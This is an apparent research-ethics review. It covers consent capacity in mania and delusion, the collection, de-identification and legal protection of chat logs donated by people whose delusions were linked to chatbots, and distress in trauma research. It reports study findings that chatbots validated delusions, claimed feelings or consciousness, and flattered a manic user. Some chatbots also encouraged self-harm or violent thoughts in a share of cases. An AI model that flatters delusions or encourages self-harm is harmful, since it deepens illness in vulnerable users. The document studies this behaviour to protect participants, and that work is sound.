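There is less research on capacity in mania. Beckett and Chaplin found that 19 of 50 patients in hospital with mania (38%) had capacity to decide about their medication. Nearly all could state a choice, but fewer than half understood their situation. Detained patients did no worse than voluntary ones. The researchers went back later to patients who were at first too ill to consent to the study, so the proportion with capacity in the first days of an episode is probably lower.

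In *Influence of mood state on capacity to consent to research* (2008), Misra, Socherman and colleagues gave consent forms for three imaginary studies to 26 people with mania and 25 people with bipolar disorder who were well. The manic group understood less on first reading, but after up to three readings the two groups no longer differed significantly. In *Bipolar Mania and Capacity to Consent* (2010), Misra, Rosenstein and colleagues add that people with mania also had trouble with appreciation (recognizing how the information applied to them) and with telling research apart from treatment, and that teaching only partly corrected these problems. Someone who feels invincible may therefore understand a risk after re-reading the form and still not take it seriously.

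Diagnosis alone doesn't settle how careful researchers should be about consent. Morena, Lippi and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity to Consent in Healthcare*, pooled six studies that compared 189 people with bipolar disorder and 324 with schizophrenia or a related illness. The bipolar group did slightly better on appreciation (a small effect size of 0.23) and no differently on the other measures of capacity. Morena and colleagues report that the difference was no longer significant among patients in remission. But the effect size only fell from 0.23 to 0.21, so the loss of significance may be due more to the smaller number of studies than to recovery.

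### When the delusion is the subject of the study

Spencer and colleagues chose the biobank because people can decide whether to join it without taking a view of their own illness. All four of their patients with delusional disorder, an illness of fixed delusions with few other symptoms, could decide about the biobank, but none could decide about treatment. A chat log study is closer to the treatment decision, because researchers want the log as a record of a delusion, while the donor may think it records a discovery. For people who are still ill, the 51% figure for the biobank is therefore probably too high, and the 31% figure for treatment may be closer. This is a guess until someone measures capacity for this kind of study.

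In this research, people can understand a study but fail to appreciate what it means for them. A woman who believes her chatbot is conscious may accurately explain that the team will read her messages, remove her name and publish percentages. If she also believes that the team will confirm the chatbot's consciousness and announce it, she has agreed to a different study from the one the team is running. The MacCAT-CR was written for clinical trials, and its appreciation questions are about personal benefit and ordinary care. A team would have to write new ones, as Spencer and colleagues did for the biobank with help from a panel of patients and carers.

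Requiring participants to agree that they were ill would exclude everyone with a current delusion, along with people who have recovered and still describe the experience as spiritual. It also demands more than consent needs. Suppose a woman asked to take part says, "You think I was psychotic. I think I was in touch with something, and you're going to print my messages as symptoms." She knows what the researchers believe and what they will do, and she can weigh it. She has appreciated what the study involves without accepting its premise. However, she may discount the embarrassment because she expects others to come to share her view. An interviewer can ask how she would feel if the paper called her experience a delusion and nobody ever changed their mind.

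Mania brings a different problem, because it makes disclosure attractive. Shah and Morrin's patient expected his recorded thoughts to bring him fame and money. When he asked ChatGPT about releasing them, it warned him against publishing an unedited two-hour voice recording but also offered him promotional and branding advice. Someone in that state may welcome a researcher who asks them to share everything. *Challenges in conducting psychiatry studies in India* notes that a patient with mania may be disposed to take undue risks and so misjudge the risks of joining a trial. Recruiters in this setting should slow down when a volunteer agrees at once and offers more than they asked for.

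Much of this research recruits online, with no clinician present. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a study of psychiatric interviews led by an AI system, participants read a consent form before registering, and the platform recorded their acceptance. The form disclosed that the interviewer was an AI system and that the interview might cause discomfort. But a recorded acceptance doesn't show whether someone is speaking too fast to follow or is on their third night without sleep. Online teams could use some clues to a person's state, such as when the form was submitted and how long the page stayed open.

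Some respondents will be ill when they click to consent. Six of the people who reported their own cases to the Human Line Project still had symptoms. For *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), nineteen people, many of them from that support group, gave informed consent and donated 390,447 messages. An ethics board that receives a similar proposal should ask how long each donor will have been well when they consent, and who will judge that.

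A chatbot may also advise someone on whether to join a study. Shah and Morrin's patient cited his chatbot's advice when he turned down medication, and any participant can paste a consent form into their existing conversation and ask what to do. Review boards already worry about pressure from doctors and relatives. A sycophantic chatbot that has told someone for months that they are a genius could put just as much pressure on them to join or refuse, and hardly any consent procedures would detect it. Researchers can easily ask, "Have you talked to the chatbot about this study, and what did it say?"

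### A man who offers 4,000 messages

Suppose a 34-year-old man left hospital three weeks ago after a manic episode. While he was ill, he used ChatGPT to work out a scheme to end inflation. He sees a university's appeal for chat logs and offers all 4,000 of his messages that evening. A researcher calls him the next day and goes through the four abilities.

He does well on understanding. He can say that the team will read and classify the messages, that software will remove names, that the study won't treat his illness, and that he can withdraw his log until the analysis begins. He would have passed an online quiz on these points.

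Appreciation takes longer to assess. The researcher asks why he thinks the team wants his messages. If he answers that economists at the university will finally see the scheme, he has failed on the most important point, whatever his quiz score. He actually says that they want to see how the chatbot wound him up, and that parts of the scheme were still pretty good, which is enough to pass on this point. When the researcher asks what is in the messages, he isn't sure, since he wrote many of them at four in the morning and hasn't looked at them since he was admitted. When pressed, he remembers writing about his debts and his sister's drinking. He can't appreciate what disclosure would mean for him if he doesn't know what he would disclose. Reading all the messages could harm him, so the researcher suggests that he look at a few days' worth with someone he trusts, or share only the weeks he remembers.

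To test his reasoning, the researcher asks him to compare sending everything now, sending part of it, and waiting until the spring. He says sending it now has no downside. When asked for one thing that could go wrong, he laughs and can't think of any. This could be high spirits, leftover mania or an ordinary dislike of forms, and one telephone call isn't enough to tell which. He expresses a choice without difficulty, and it is the same choice as the night before, but three weeks after an episode, one day of consistency is weak evidence that the choice is stable.

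If a man offers to donate his chatbot conversation before his sleep and mood are steady, the researcher shouldn't turn him away, but shouldn't take the file yet either. Waiting does little harm, because the conversation is already over and won't change in two months. The main danger is that he deletes it out of shame, which he has every right to do, or loses his account. So the researcher explains how to save his own copy and books a second call. If he still wants to donate once his sleep and mood have been steady for some weeks, and he can name a risk or two, his consent is sound.

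### Why American rules leave this to the board

The Common Rule would not require the researcher to make that telephone call. It requires "additional safeguards" for people with impaired capacity but does not specify them. NIH's *Research Involving Individuals with Questionable Capacity to Consent* (1999) notes that federal regulations have special provisions for research with children, prisoners and pregnant women, but none for this group.

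Two federal attempts to close this gap have failed. The commission that wrote the Belmont Report also reported in 1978 on research with people institutionalised as "mentally infirm". The health department proposed rules that year but never finalised them. In 1998 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised President Clinton, published *Research Involving Persons with Mental Disorders That May Affect Decisionmaking Capacity*. It recommended that an independent professional assess capacity in any study that posed more than minimal risk, and that a national panel consider the riskier studies that offered participants no benefit. These proposals never became regulations either. Psychiatrists objected that rules for mental disorders alone would stigmatise patients, since a stroke or a stay in intensive care can impair judgement too. A few months after the commission's report, NIH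 published advice rather than rules. Its central idea is a sliding scale, on which safeguards increase with the severity of the impairment, the risk of the study, or both.

Ten years later, a federal committee, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), tried again. Its subcommittee studied what it called a "history of failed efforts to regulate", and SACHRP approved the resulting recommendations in 2008 and 2009. In eight of the ten proposals in *Recommendations Regarding Research Involving Individuals with Impaired Decision-making*, SACHRP asked for guidance rather than regulation, because guidance is quicker to issue and easier to adapt. The recommendations describe capacity as a continuum that varies with the task and over time. Researchers should match the method of assessment to the risk, and reassess people and seek consent again when their capacity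 is likely to change. Impaired capacity doesn't by itself rule out expedited review, provided the reviewer has relevant expertise.

When someone else consents on a participant's behalf and the study offers no direct benefit, SACHRP would normally cap the risk at a minor increase over minimal risk, but it would allow moderate risk in exceptional cases of vital importance. It also warns boards not to waive consent merely because participants cannot give it.

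SACHRP's ninth recommendation called for a regulation on who may consent for an adult who cannot. The Common Rule leaves that to state law, and most state laws did not address research. The revised rule partly fills this gap. Kim notes that where no law applies, an institution can now follow its own policy on surrogates, which federal officials had not previously accepted. The rest of SACHRP's list has no legal force, but a review board could adopt nearly all of it now as local policy.

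Britain's Mental Capacity Act lets researchers include people who lack capacity if the study concerns the condition that impairs them and couldn't be done as effectively with only people who can consent. Researchers must ask a consultee, usually a relative or friend, what the person would have wanted, and must respect any sign of objection. If the study won't benefit the participant, it must pose negligible risk and not interfere significantly with their privacy. Reading months of someone's private conversations looks like a significant interference, so a British ethics committee could rarely let someone's full chat log be donated on a consultee's advice alone.

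### What a board can ask for

| Remedy | What it can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening quiz | Catches people who have not taken in the facts, and works online | Passes people whose appreciation has failed |
| Waiting period | Shows whether the choice lasts, and gives sleep and mood time to settle | Some volunteers lose interest or delete their logs |
| Second consent after recovery | Hands the decision back to the person once they are well | The team must stay in touch, and loses the data of those who now refuse |
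| Advance directive | Records what the person wanted when well | Few people write one, and it may not fit the study that comes along |
| Surrogate | Lets the most unwell take part | The surrogate may be wrong about the person's wishes, or in conflict with them |
| Exclusion | Avoids invalid consent altogether | Leaves out the people the research is about |

A quiz is worth including because ordinary consent procedures can miss people who lack the capacity to consent. MDedge's *Bipolar patients' ability to consent can be measured with MacCAT-CR* reports on 50 people with bipolar disorder who had already agreed to join a treatment trial. Researchers then gave them the MacCAT-CR, found that four lacked capacity, and explained the study to those four again. But NIH cautioned that answering factual questions may not be enough, because the most important thing is how a person thinks the risks and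 alternatives apply to them. The easiest improvement is to add one open question asking respondents to type why they think the team wants their messages, provided that a person reads the answers.

There is good evidence for asking participants to consent again, even if they were competent when they joined. *Changes in capacity to consent over time* (2013) reports on 161 people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder who were tested five times over two years and had their misunderstandings corrected at the visits. Capacity was fairly stable overall but varied greatly between people. Most of the gains from correction were gone by the next visit, so someone who understood in January that they could withdraw may not know it in April. This is a reason for studies that collect logs every month to have a short conversation about consent at each contact instead of using one long form at the start.

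The trial in *Sustaining remission of psychotic depression* changed its consent requirements as patients recovered. Patients too ill to decide could enter the first phase, in which everyone received treatment, if they assented (showed that they were willing) and a surrogate consented. Capacity was determined by an independent clinician or with the MacCAT-CR. Only patients who had recovered or nearly recovered could go on to the randomised phase, and they had to consent for themselves. A study that follows people's sleep and chatbot use from admission could do the same, but it should also let patients who refuse consent on recovery have their earlier data destroyed.

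In principle, an advance directive suits a recurring illness. *Evaluation of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Koukopoulos, 2020) found better capacity in bipolar patients whose mood was stable than in those hospitalized with an acute episode, and recommends recording wishes during the stable period. Kim calls research directives a nice idea but unrealistic. He prefers to have people name a proxy at the time of the study, which they may be able to do even when they cannot consent to the study itself. A more limited directive could work for people who have already had an episode linked to a chatbot. They would add a line to their crisis plan saying whether researchers may approach them during another episode, and through whom.

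The public strongly supports surrogate consent in dementia research. In a survey of 1,463 Americans that Kim reports, between 68% and 83% would let families decide, depending on the procedure. In a later study, people became more definite in their views after a day of discussion. Chatbot cases are harder because a man who thinks his chatbot is conscious may have spent months fighting with his wife about it, whereas a man with dementia and his wife usually want the same thing. SACHRP's order of surrogates puts someone the person chose while capable ahead of any relative, which helps if the person chose someone. Surrogates also can't judge whether disclosing a chat log is acceptable without knowing what it contains, and for many people a spouse reading it would be the worst disclosure of all. Surrogate consent makes sense for hospital research during an acute illness, but for old conversations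 it is better to wait until the person can decide.

### Protecting people and shutting them out

Past research abuses are one reason for caution. Kim recalls that Henry Beecher's 1966 article on unethical medical experiments gave 22 examples, and that at least nine involved people who would probably have struggled to consent. Sharing private logs is another reason, because people can't get a log back from everyone who has read it, and those most eager to share may regret it most. Passing a capacity test also doesn't guarantee a fair choice. Kim contrasts a retired professor with Alzheimer's disease, who can't consent alone but has a devoted family and badly wants to join a trial, with a man with schizophrenia who meets the threshold but is poor, isolated and estranged from his relatives. The man with schizophrenia can legally sign for himself, but he probably needs more help.

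A diagnosis alone doesn't justify excluding someone from research. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso et al., 2020) concludes from eleven reviews that up to three-quarters of psychiatric patients may be able to make decisions about their medical care, and that the impairments are temporary and respond to simpler information and support. One of those reviews estimated that 45% of patients in psychiatric settings and 34% in general medical settings lacked capacity, a difference that was not statistically significant. Research still goes ahead in general hospitals, where researchers assess the patients who seem confused and enrol the rest. *No research for the decisionally-impaired mentally ill*, a paper on Montenegro, argues for the same individual approach in psychiatry.

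The United Nations committee that oversees the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities holds that capacity tests are discriminatory, and that everyone should get support in making their own decisions instead of having a surrogate decide for them. The committee is right to emphasize support, such as re-reading a form three times. But its position gives a researcher no grounds for declining a file from a man who is sending it because he believes the chatbot has ordered him to. Declining the file for a month protects the wishes he will have when he is well, which are also his own.

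Excluding people who fail a first capacity assessment also distorts the findings. In Spencer and colleagues' sample, patients with more schooling were more likely to have the capacity to consent to research. A study that excludes people this way will lean towards educated people with milder illness, so researchers might conclude that chatbot-associated delusions are usually brief and end well. Ethics boards can limit this problem by requiring researchers to explain the study better and reassess volunteers before turning them away, and to publish how many they declined for lack of capacity and how they decided.

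## Collecting and protecting chat logs

Even after a donor gives valid consent, researchers hold a file that may reveal more than a medical record does. The Stanford study by Moore and colleagues is the fullest example so far of how researchers handle such files. Its 19 chat logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One log has 121,415 messages exchanged over 583 days, while five people donated only one conversation each.

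### How the Stanford team collected its logs

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the Stanford project SPIRALS ran an online survey about chatbots that cause harm unintentionally. People heard of it through press coverage, a private social media site and word of mouth. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their cases, and others came through the Human Line Project, which also supplied reports to King's College London. Every question was optional, and so was uploading a chat log. The SPIRALS recruitment page also makes transcripts optional, so people can report harm without sharing any conversations.

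The Human Line Project arranged, with the individuals' consent, for identifiers to be removed from its logs before Stanford saw them, and it passed on no ages or genders. Logs that people uploaded through the survey went straight to the university without this earlier step. Before the analysis, the Stanford team searched the logs for names, email addresses and phone numbers with Presidio, a Microsoft program, and replaced any it found with invented details.

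Relatives supplied some of the logs. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so somebody else must have handed over that conversation.

Five researchers read samples from every log and three logs in full, and the team used this reading to develop 28 codes, which are labels for things such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message. The researchers checked 560 of its judgements and found that it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Two of them also read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts. Boards should insist on this second reading, because without it 51 messages would have been wrongly counted as violent.

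The team will not release the full logs, but its paper quotes short passages and summarises each person's story in a few sentences. The team excluded logs in languages other than English, files it could not easily parse, and logs without signs of delusion. The people who sent the excluded logs gave up some privacy without contributing to the study. An ethics board can require researchers to delete unused logs as soon as they have made their selection.

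### What the logs showed

Moore and colleagues found that users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and that chatbots implied they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of theirs. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of cases, and it encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. It discouraged violent thoughts in only 17% of cases. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often it encouraged violent thoughts, 17% and a third, both based on only 82 messages.

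For *The Dynamics of Delusion*, an overlapping team used the logs to study whether the user or the chatbot drives the delusion. The researchers marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds of more from both the user and the chatbot, with an effect that fades turn by turn. At its peak, the user's influence on the chatbot was about four and a half times as strong as the chatbot's influence on the user, but it faded in roughly half the time. Over whole conversations, the largest effect was the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier messages. On average, this roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, while the chatbot's influence on the user raised the user's odds by nearly half.

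A version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fitted the data much worse. The chatbot's messages helped predict the user's later ones even after accounting for what the user had already written, which is some evidence that heavy chatbot use is not only a symptom. It does not establish a cause, since several sleepless nights could make a user more insistent and so affect both sides of the conversation.

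Using simulated users might have spared these people the intrusion. Jared Moore, who led the study, told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that his earlier work had used simulation and that real users' data seemed the natural next step. A result from *DelusionEval*, a later study that replays excerpts from the logs to newer chatbots, supports the use of real logs. GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original conversations, gave delusional replies to 50% of the replayed messages, compared with 86% in the originals. Some of the gap arises because the team had picked out the worst excerpts. But the chatbot people used may also have had a memory of past conversations and hidden instructions that a laboratory test leaves out. A board could reasonably decide that real logs were necessary, provided the researchers could protect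 them.

### Whether months of conversation can be anonymous

Some of the 19 people who donated logs for the Stanford paper had already given them to journalists and appeared in prominent news stories. A reader who remembers one of these stories could probably match it to a summary in the paper. The story will already have made the delusion public, but the summary may also mention sexual role-play, a psychiatric diagnosis or thoughts of violence, and agreeing to a magazine profile does not mean agreeing to disclose these details. The paper also lists the number of messages in each log and, for many, the number of days it covers. A former partner who still has the donor's password could check those figures against the account.

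Removing names from chat logs still leaves other details that can identify someone. Software can find a phone number, but it is unlikely to flag a sentence about running the only bakery in a small town. For *DelusionEval*, eight members of the team reread the chosen excerpts by hand and found identifiers that the software had missed. Those excerpts were at most 20 messages long and made up no more than about 3% of the collection. For longer stretches, the researchers judged reliable de-identification "infeasible". An applicant who promises to de-identify months of conversation can therefore expect, at best, that software will remove most of the names. The logs still need the same protection as identifiable records, with encrypted storage, a short list of readers and a date for deletion.

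A chatbot with web access can take a two-sentence summary of a participant's case and look for news stories, forum posts or court filings that match it, which used to take a patient reader. Researchers can run the same search on their own drafts. Britain's data protection regulator recommends a "motivated intruder" test, in which someone with ordinary skills and a motive tries to identify the people in a dataset. Before publication, a colleague who has never seen the logs could try this with the summaries and quotations. If the colleague identifies anyone, the team can merge summaries, paraphrase quotations or drop details. Participants who are already known to the public should have a chance to approve what the paper will add.

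Sharing excerpts with other researchers raises the risk again. Under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026), approved researchers can obtain 725 excerpts for non-commercial work. They may not try to identify or contact anyone, combine the excerpts with other sources in a way that could identify someone, or pass the data on. If Stanford ends their access, they must destroy their copies. A contract like this deters academics, whose careers could suffer if they broke it, but it doesn't bind a stranger who obtains a leaked copy. The safer plan in *The Dynamics of Delusion* is to release only the yes-or-no label for each message, without text or timestamps. Other researchers could then check the statistics without reading anything participants wrote.

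### Other people in the log

Users tell chatbots about their families, colleagues and therapists. A man might paste in his wife's text message and ask what she really meant. If he donates the log, software may replace her name, but it leaves the words "my wife", so anyone who identifies him can identify her too. If he was delusional when he wrote it, what he said about her may also be false, for example that she was poisoning him.

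Asking everyone mentioned in a log for consent would usually do more harm than good. A letter to a participant's wife, for example, would reveal that her husband had discussed her with a chatbot and given the conversation to a university. A waiver of consent is better, provided the researchers delete pasted messages and documents before coding and never quote a passage about a relative, colleague or therapist. If a relative offers the log of a living person, researchers should decline it until that person agrees, because the relative would be giving away somebody else's conversation.

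Donors may not know everything their file contains. Moore and colleagues explain that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, which includes the original versions of messages the user edited and replies the user asked the chatbot to regenerate. The Stanford team analysed one branch of each conversation. A donor who edited a message to remove a colleague's name would still have sent the university both versions. Researchers can delete the unused branches on arrival or give donors a tool that removes them before upload.

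### Where the text goes when an AI model reads it

Each of the 28 codes had its own instructions, and Gemini saw three earlier messages alongside each one it judged, so Google's systems processed the same intimate text many times. A board needs to see the terms that apply and find out whether the company keeps the text, for how long, whether its staff can read it, and whether it may train on it. Free accounts often allow training. Paid business accounts usually don't, though the company may still store text for some weeks to check for abuse. These checks tend to flag conversations full of suicidal and violent statements for a human to read.

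The alternative is to run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on the university's own computers. It might make more mistakes than the best commercial model, but a team can measure that on a sample, and 78% agreement with human raters is not a demanding standard. If the local model comes close, the case for sending the text to a company is weak.

Some donors would also object to the company itself. Several participants in the Stanford study had developed delusions about AI developers, and many people in support groups blame one company for what happened to them. Such a person might accept psychologists' involvement but not OpenAI's. OpenAI and Google gave the Stanford team free use of their models, and OpenAI also gave the team money. Both companies also supported *DelusionEval*, OpenAI through a grant programme worth up to $2 million that it announced in *Funding grants for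 new research into AI and mental health* (2025). None of this shows that the companies influenced the findings, but donors should hear about it before they decide.

*DelusionEval* shows that donated logs can later be fed to commercial chatbots. The team replayed 589 excerpts from 18 of the participants to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba, and found that chatbots behave worse deep into a conversation. The rate at which they failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41% when the researchers put 350 more messages before the excerpt. To measure this, the team had to send long stretches of conversation to chatbots, including OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.4, even though it considered these stretches impossible to de-identify reliably and kept them out of the shared dataset.

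Testing a chatbot on the logs leaves it unchanged, but a model trained on them may later reproduce pieces of the text, and one person's words are hard to remove from it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* suggests training simulated users on real delusional conversations so that developers can test chatbots against them. This is a sensible idea that could spare people at risk from taking part in experiments, but the simulated users would imitate 19 real people during their delusions. Donors should be able to allow testing and refuse training, and a form that asks only for consent to "future research" doesn't give them that choice.

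### Taking a log back

Under the Common Rule, participants can withdraw at any time, but US guidance lets researchers keep using the data they already have. That is a poor rule for a chat log that someone donated soon after an episode, though it may be acceptable for a healthy volunteer's blood sample. Researchers can go beyond this minimum by promising to delete the log, its labels and any excerpts on request.

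To honor a request to withdraw, researchers must be able to find that participant's chat log. If the Human Line Project sent Stanford a log without a name, the team cannot do this unless someone keeps a list matching names to file numbers. That list is itself a risk, but a support group or an independent office can hold it so that nobody has both the list and the logs. Published quotations will stay in print, and other researchers may already have copies of the excerpts. Stanford's data use agreement has no procedure for removing one participant's excerpts from those copies. The team could add one, since the university can update the terms and notify everyone with access.

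### When a court wants the logs

In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. OpenAI normally has its own copy of a user's conversations, so lawyers on either side would rarely need the researchers' copy, though they might want it if the user had deleted the account. OpenAI's lawyers might also want interview notes in which a participant describes earlier illness or drug use, and the plaintiffs' lawyers might want the labelled logs to show a pattern. Divorce is probably more likely to cause trouble for the ordinary donor, because a spouse's lawyer who knows about the study could demand the log for a custody hearing.

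American courts protect what participants tell researchers less clearly than what patients tell psychotherapists. For example, researchers at Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that their recorded interviews would stay sealed until the interviewees died. In 2011, US prosecutors acting for British police demanded the recordings, and the college had to hand over some of them.

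A Certificate of Confidentiality gives much stronger protection. This federal certificate, usually issued by NIH, forbids researchers to disclose identifiable, sensitive information in any civil, criminal or legislative proceeding unless the participant consents. Studies with NIH funding receive one automatically. Teams with other funding, such as the National Science Foundation grant that partly funded the Stanford work, generally have to apply. The certificate also binds other researchers who receive the data.

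A Certificate of Confidentiality does not override laws that require people to report certain things, such as child abuse. It covers the research copy of a log but not the copies on the donor's laptop or the chatbot company's servers. It may not cover a support group's files if the group collected them for its own purposes before any study began. A donor who sues a chatbot company will probably have to produce their own log whatever the university does. Britain has no equivalent, so a British team can promise to resist a court order but not to defeat it. Boards should ask for the certificate before the first log arrives and reject any consent form that says the data will stay confidential "in all circumstances".

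### Linking logs to treatment records

The Stanford team had no diagnoses, so it could not tell who was ill, or when. Hospital records include diagnoses but capture little about chatbot use, and Østergaard told PsyPost that his Danish search of them had found only "the tip of the iceberg". Linking people's chat logs to their treatment records would show whether their chatbot use grew before or after their symptoms, which would help researchers judge whether it is a symptom or a cause.

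In January, UCSF (2026) announced that its psychiatrists would do this with scientists at Stanford, starting later in the year. By the autumn, according to UCSF Magazine, Sarma's group was recruiting patients, and he was still hoping for findings. He wants to identify markers of each illness in the logs. He told UCSF that companies might use such markers to restrict access for a user in crisis or to alert a child's parents.

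The nearest comparable study suggests caution about markers. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected the histories of 766 volunteers who had filled in a depression questionnaire. The quarter with at least moderate symptoms had more of their conversations late at night (14.2% against 9.7%) and more about mental health (5.7% against 3.1%). But the best predictor based on language was barely better than chance. Given one person with such symptoms and one without, it would rank them correctly 59% of the time, against 50% by guessing. Only about a third of the people it flagged had the symptoms. Mania and psychosis may change someone's writing more than depression does, and the UCSF group has clinical records, whereas Sehgal and colleagues had a two-week questionnaire. Still, the consent form should not present an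 early warning system as a likely result. Some patients would also want to know that the research might help a company to cut off people like them.

Linking chat logs to medical records makes a leak more harmful, because it would expose a person's private thoughts together with a confirmed diagnosis. The logs should stay out of the patient's medical chart, where other staff could read them and a court could obtain them more easily. The clinician who treats the patient should not do the recruiting, since patients find it hard to refuse someone who controls their prescriptions. One person can match logs to records by code number without reading either. Researchers can also shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the order of events and hides when they happened, although a mention of an election in the text could still reveal the date.

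The board also needs to know who else will receive the data. AIMHealth, the group that runs the study, says it works with startups and other industry partners. That is common in medical research, but patients may not expect it when the invitation comes from their own clinic.

### A support group as go-between

The Human Line Project has access that a university would struggle to get alone. By June 2026 it had collected almost 450 stories from 31 countries, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). People who have been through a delusional episode may be ashamed of it, or wary of psychiatrists after a forced admission, and they are more likely to trust others who have had the same experience. The group also lets researchers study a log without learning whose it is, and it can pass on any later questions to the donor.

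The group also has its own interests. Etienne Brisson founded it after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and began to cut off his family. Brisson decided that collecting evidence of harm was the best way to compel regulation. That is a legitimate aim, but it affects who comes forward. Someone who thinks the chatbot helped them through an episode, or had little to do with it, has no reason to submit a story. Brisson says that only about 5% of the cases began with a person looking for therapy, and he acknowledges the selection bias. The figure describes the group's members, so it can't be used to infer how most such episodes begin.

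Members who rely on the group for support may also find it hard to say no, because they could worry about disappointing it even if nobody pressures them. And researchers keep returning to the same few people. Most of the Stanford papers draw on the same logs, and Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed people with similar experiences, many of whom had also donated logs. Each new publication adds details that make these people easier to identify, and a board that reviews one study at a time will not notice the growing risk. Researchers should list every earlier study that used the same participants.

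The arrangement works best when the support group passes on invitations but doesn't learn who accepted. Someone outside both the group and the research team can then take consent and keep the list of names. The group loses some control and the researchers no longer receive a finished batch of files, but members can refuse without anyone in the group knowing. Because the group gives logs to regulators as well as researchers, it should also tell the ethics board who else receives them and whether it has any connection to lawsuits.

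### What the consent form should contain

The form should be short enough to go through aloud, with separate yes-or-no answers where the donor has a real choice. It needs to cover:

- **The file.** What a chatbot export includes, such as edited messages, pasted documents and other people's words, and how to send only part of it or remove passages first.
- **The readers.** Which people will read the log, and whether any of them treats the donor or works for a chatbot company.
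- **AI models.** Which company's model will process the text, whether the company keeps it, and whether the donor can refuse and still take part.
- **Anonymity.** A plain statement that software will remove most names, that someone who knows the donor might still recognise them, and that past publicity makes this more likely.
- **Quotations and summaries.** Separate permission for exact quotations, paraphrases and a summary of the donor's story, with an offer to check the summary before publication.
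- **Reuse.** Separate permission for sharing excerpts with other researchers, testing chatbots on them and training models on them. If the donor leaves a box blank, the answer is no.
- **Medical records.** Which parts of the record the team will link to the log, over what dates, and a promise that the log will stay out of the chart.
- **Withdrawal.** Whom to contact, what the team will delete, and the date after which it can no longer recall shared excerpts or change published text.
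- **The law.** Whether the study has a Certificate of Confidentiality, what that leaves unprotected, and advice to speak to a lawyer first for anyone involved in a lawsuit or custody case.
- **Danger.** What the team will do if it finds a suicide plan or a threat, and how long it may be before anyone reads the log.
- **Money and go-betweens.** Who funds the study, including gifts and free use of AI models, and what any support group gets from its part in it.
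- **Relapse or death.** Someone the donor trusts to speak for them about the log if they become too ill to decide, or die.

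## Distress from going back over the conversations

Some studies also ask the people who wrote the messages to discuss or reread them. Ethics boards worry that this will cause retraumatization, which is renewed distress or symptoms set off by being made to revisit a harmful experience. Researchers don't agree on a definition, and the American diagnostic manual of mental disorders doesn't mention the term. A board that uses it may mean any of three harms.

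Going back over the conversations may upset a participant for an hour or an evening, as describing a divorce upsets many people. This usually passes without help. Trauma symptoms such as nightmares, constant alertness or memories that intrude for weeks may also return, and these may need treatment. If the delusion itself returns, the participant needs urgent attention but may not feel bad. For example, a man who rereads his chatbot's praise for his theory could decide he was right all along and leave the interview happier.

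### What trauma research has found

Most of the evidence is about whether participants get upset. In *Does it hurt to ask?*, Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues (2015) pooled 70 samples in which researchers asked 73,959 adults about trauma. The questions caused some immediate but not extreme distress. People with a history of trauma or with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were more distressed than others, especially in interviews. Participants generally found the research a positive experience and did not regret taking part, whether or not they had PTSD.

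Estimates of how many participants are upset vary widely. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about 25% of adults reported some distressing effect, but the middle half of the results ranged from 4% to 50%. Part of the variation comes from what researchers ask people to do. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* describes a study of 100 women with PTSD who had three days of assessment before psychotherapy. The questionnaires were distressing or very distressing for 8% of the women, the clinical interview for 19%, and talking about the trauma for 53%. Even so, 95% were willing to go through similar assessments again.

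The distress also seems to fade. *The ethics of doing nothing*, which is about research with people bereaved by suicide, concludes from earlier trauma studies that a minority of participants become distressed and that the distress quickly diminishes. In a harsher test than answering questions, psychologists played a recording of a sexual assault to 62 women who had been raped and 79 who had not. Immediately afterwards, 94% of the participants said they would still have agreed to take part had they known what it would be like, and 87% said so three to eight weeks later.

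Few of these studies had a control group, so they can't separate distress caused by the research from distress that participants would have felt that day anyway. *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*, by Paing, O'Keefe and colleagues, reports two experiments that address this. In one, 337 people completed both a neutral survey and a survey on anxiety and depression, and the sensitive questions raised distress by a tenth of a standard deviation. In the other, 871 people either answered questions about trauma symptoms or did not, and any difference in distress was smaller than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. However, the people asked about trauma agreed more often that the research had made them think about things they didn't want to think about.

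Ethics boards have little reason to worry about surveys. Van der Velden, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found no sign that people who felt burdened by a trauma survey were less likely to answer later ones, and they advise boards to worry even less.

### Asking about suicide

Many board members believe that asking about suicide could give participants the idea. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of ethics committee members were concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

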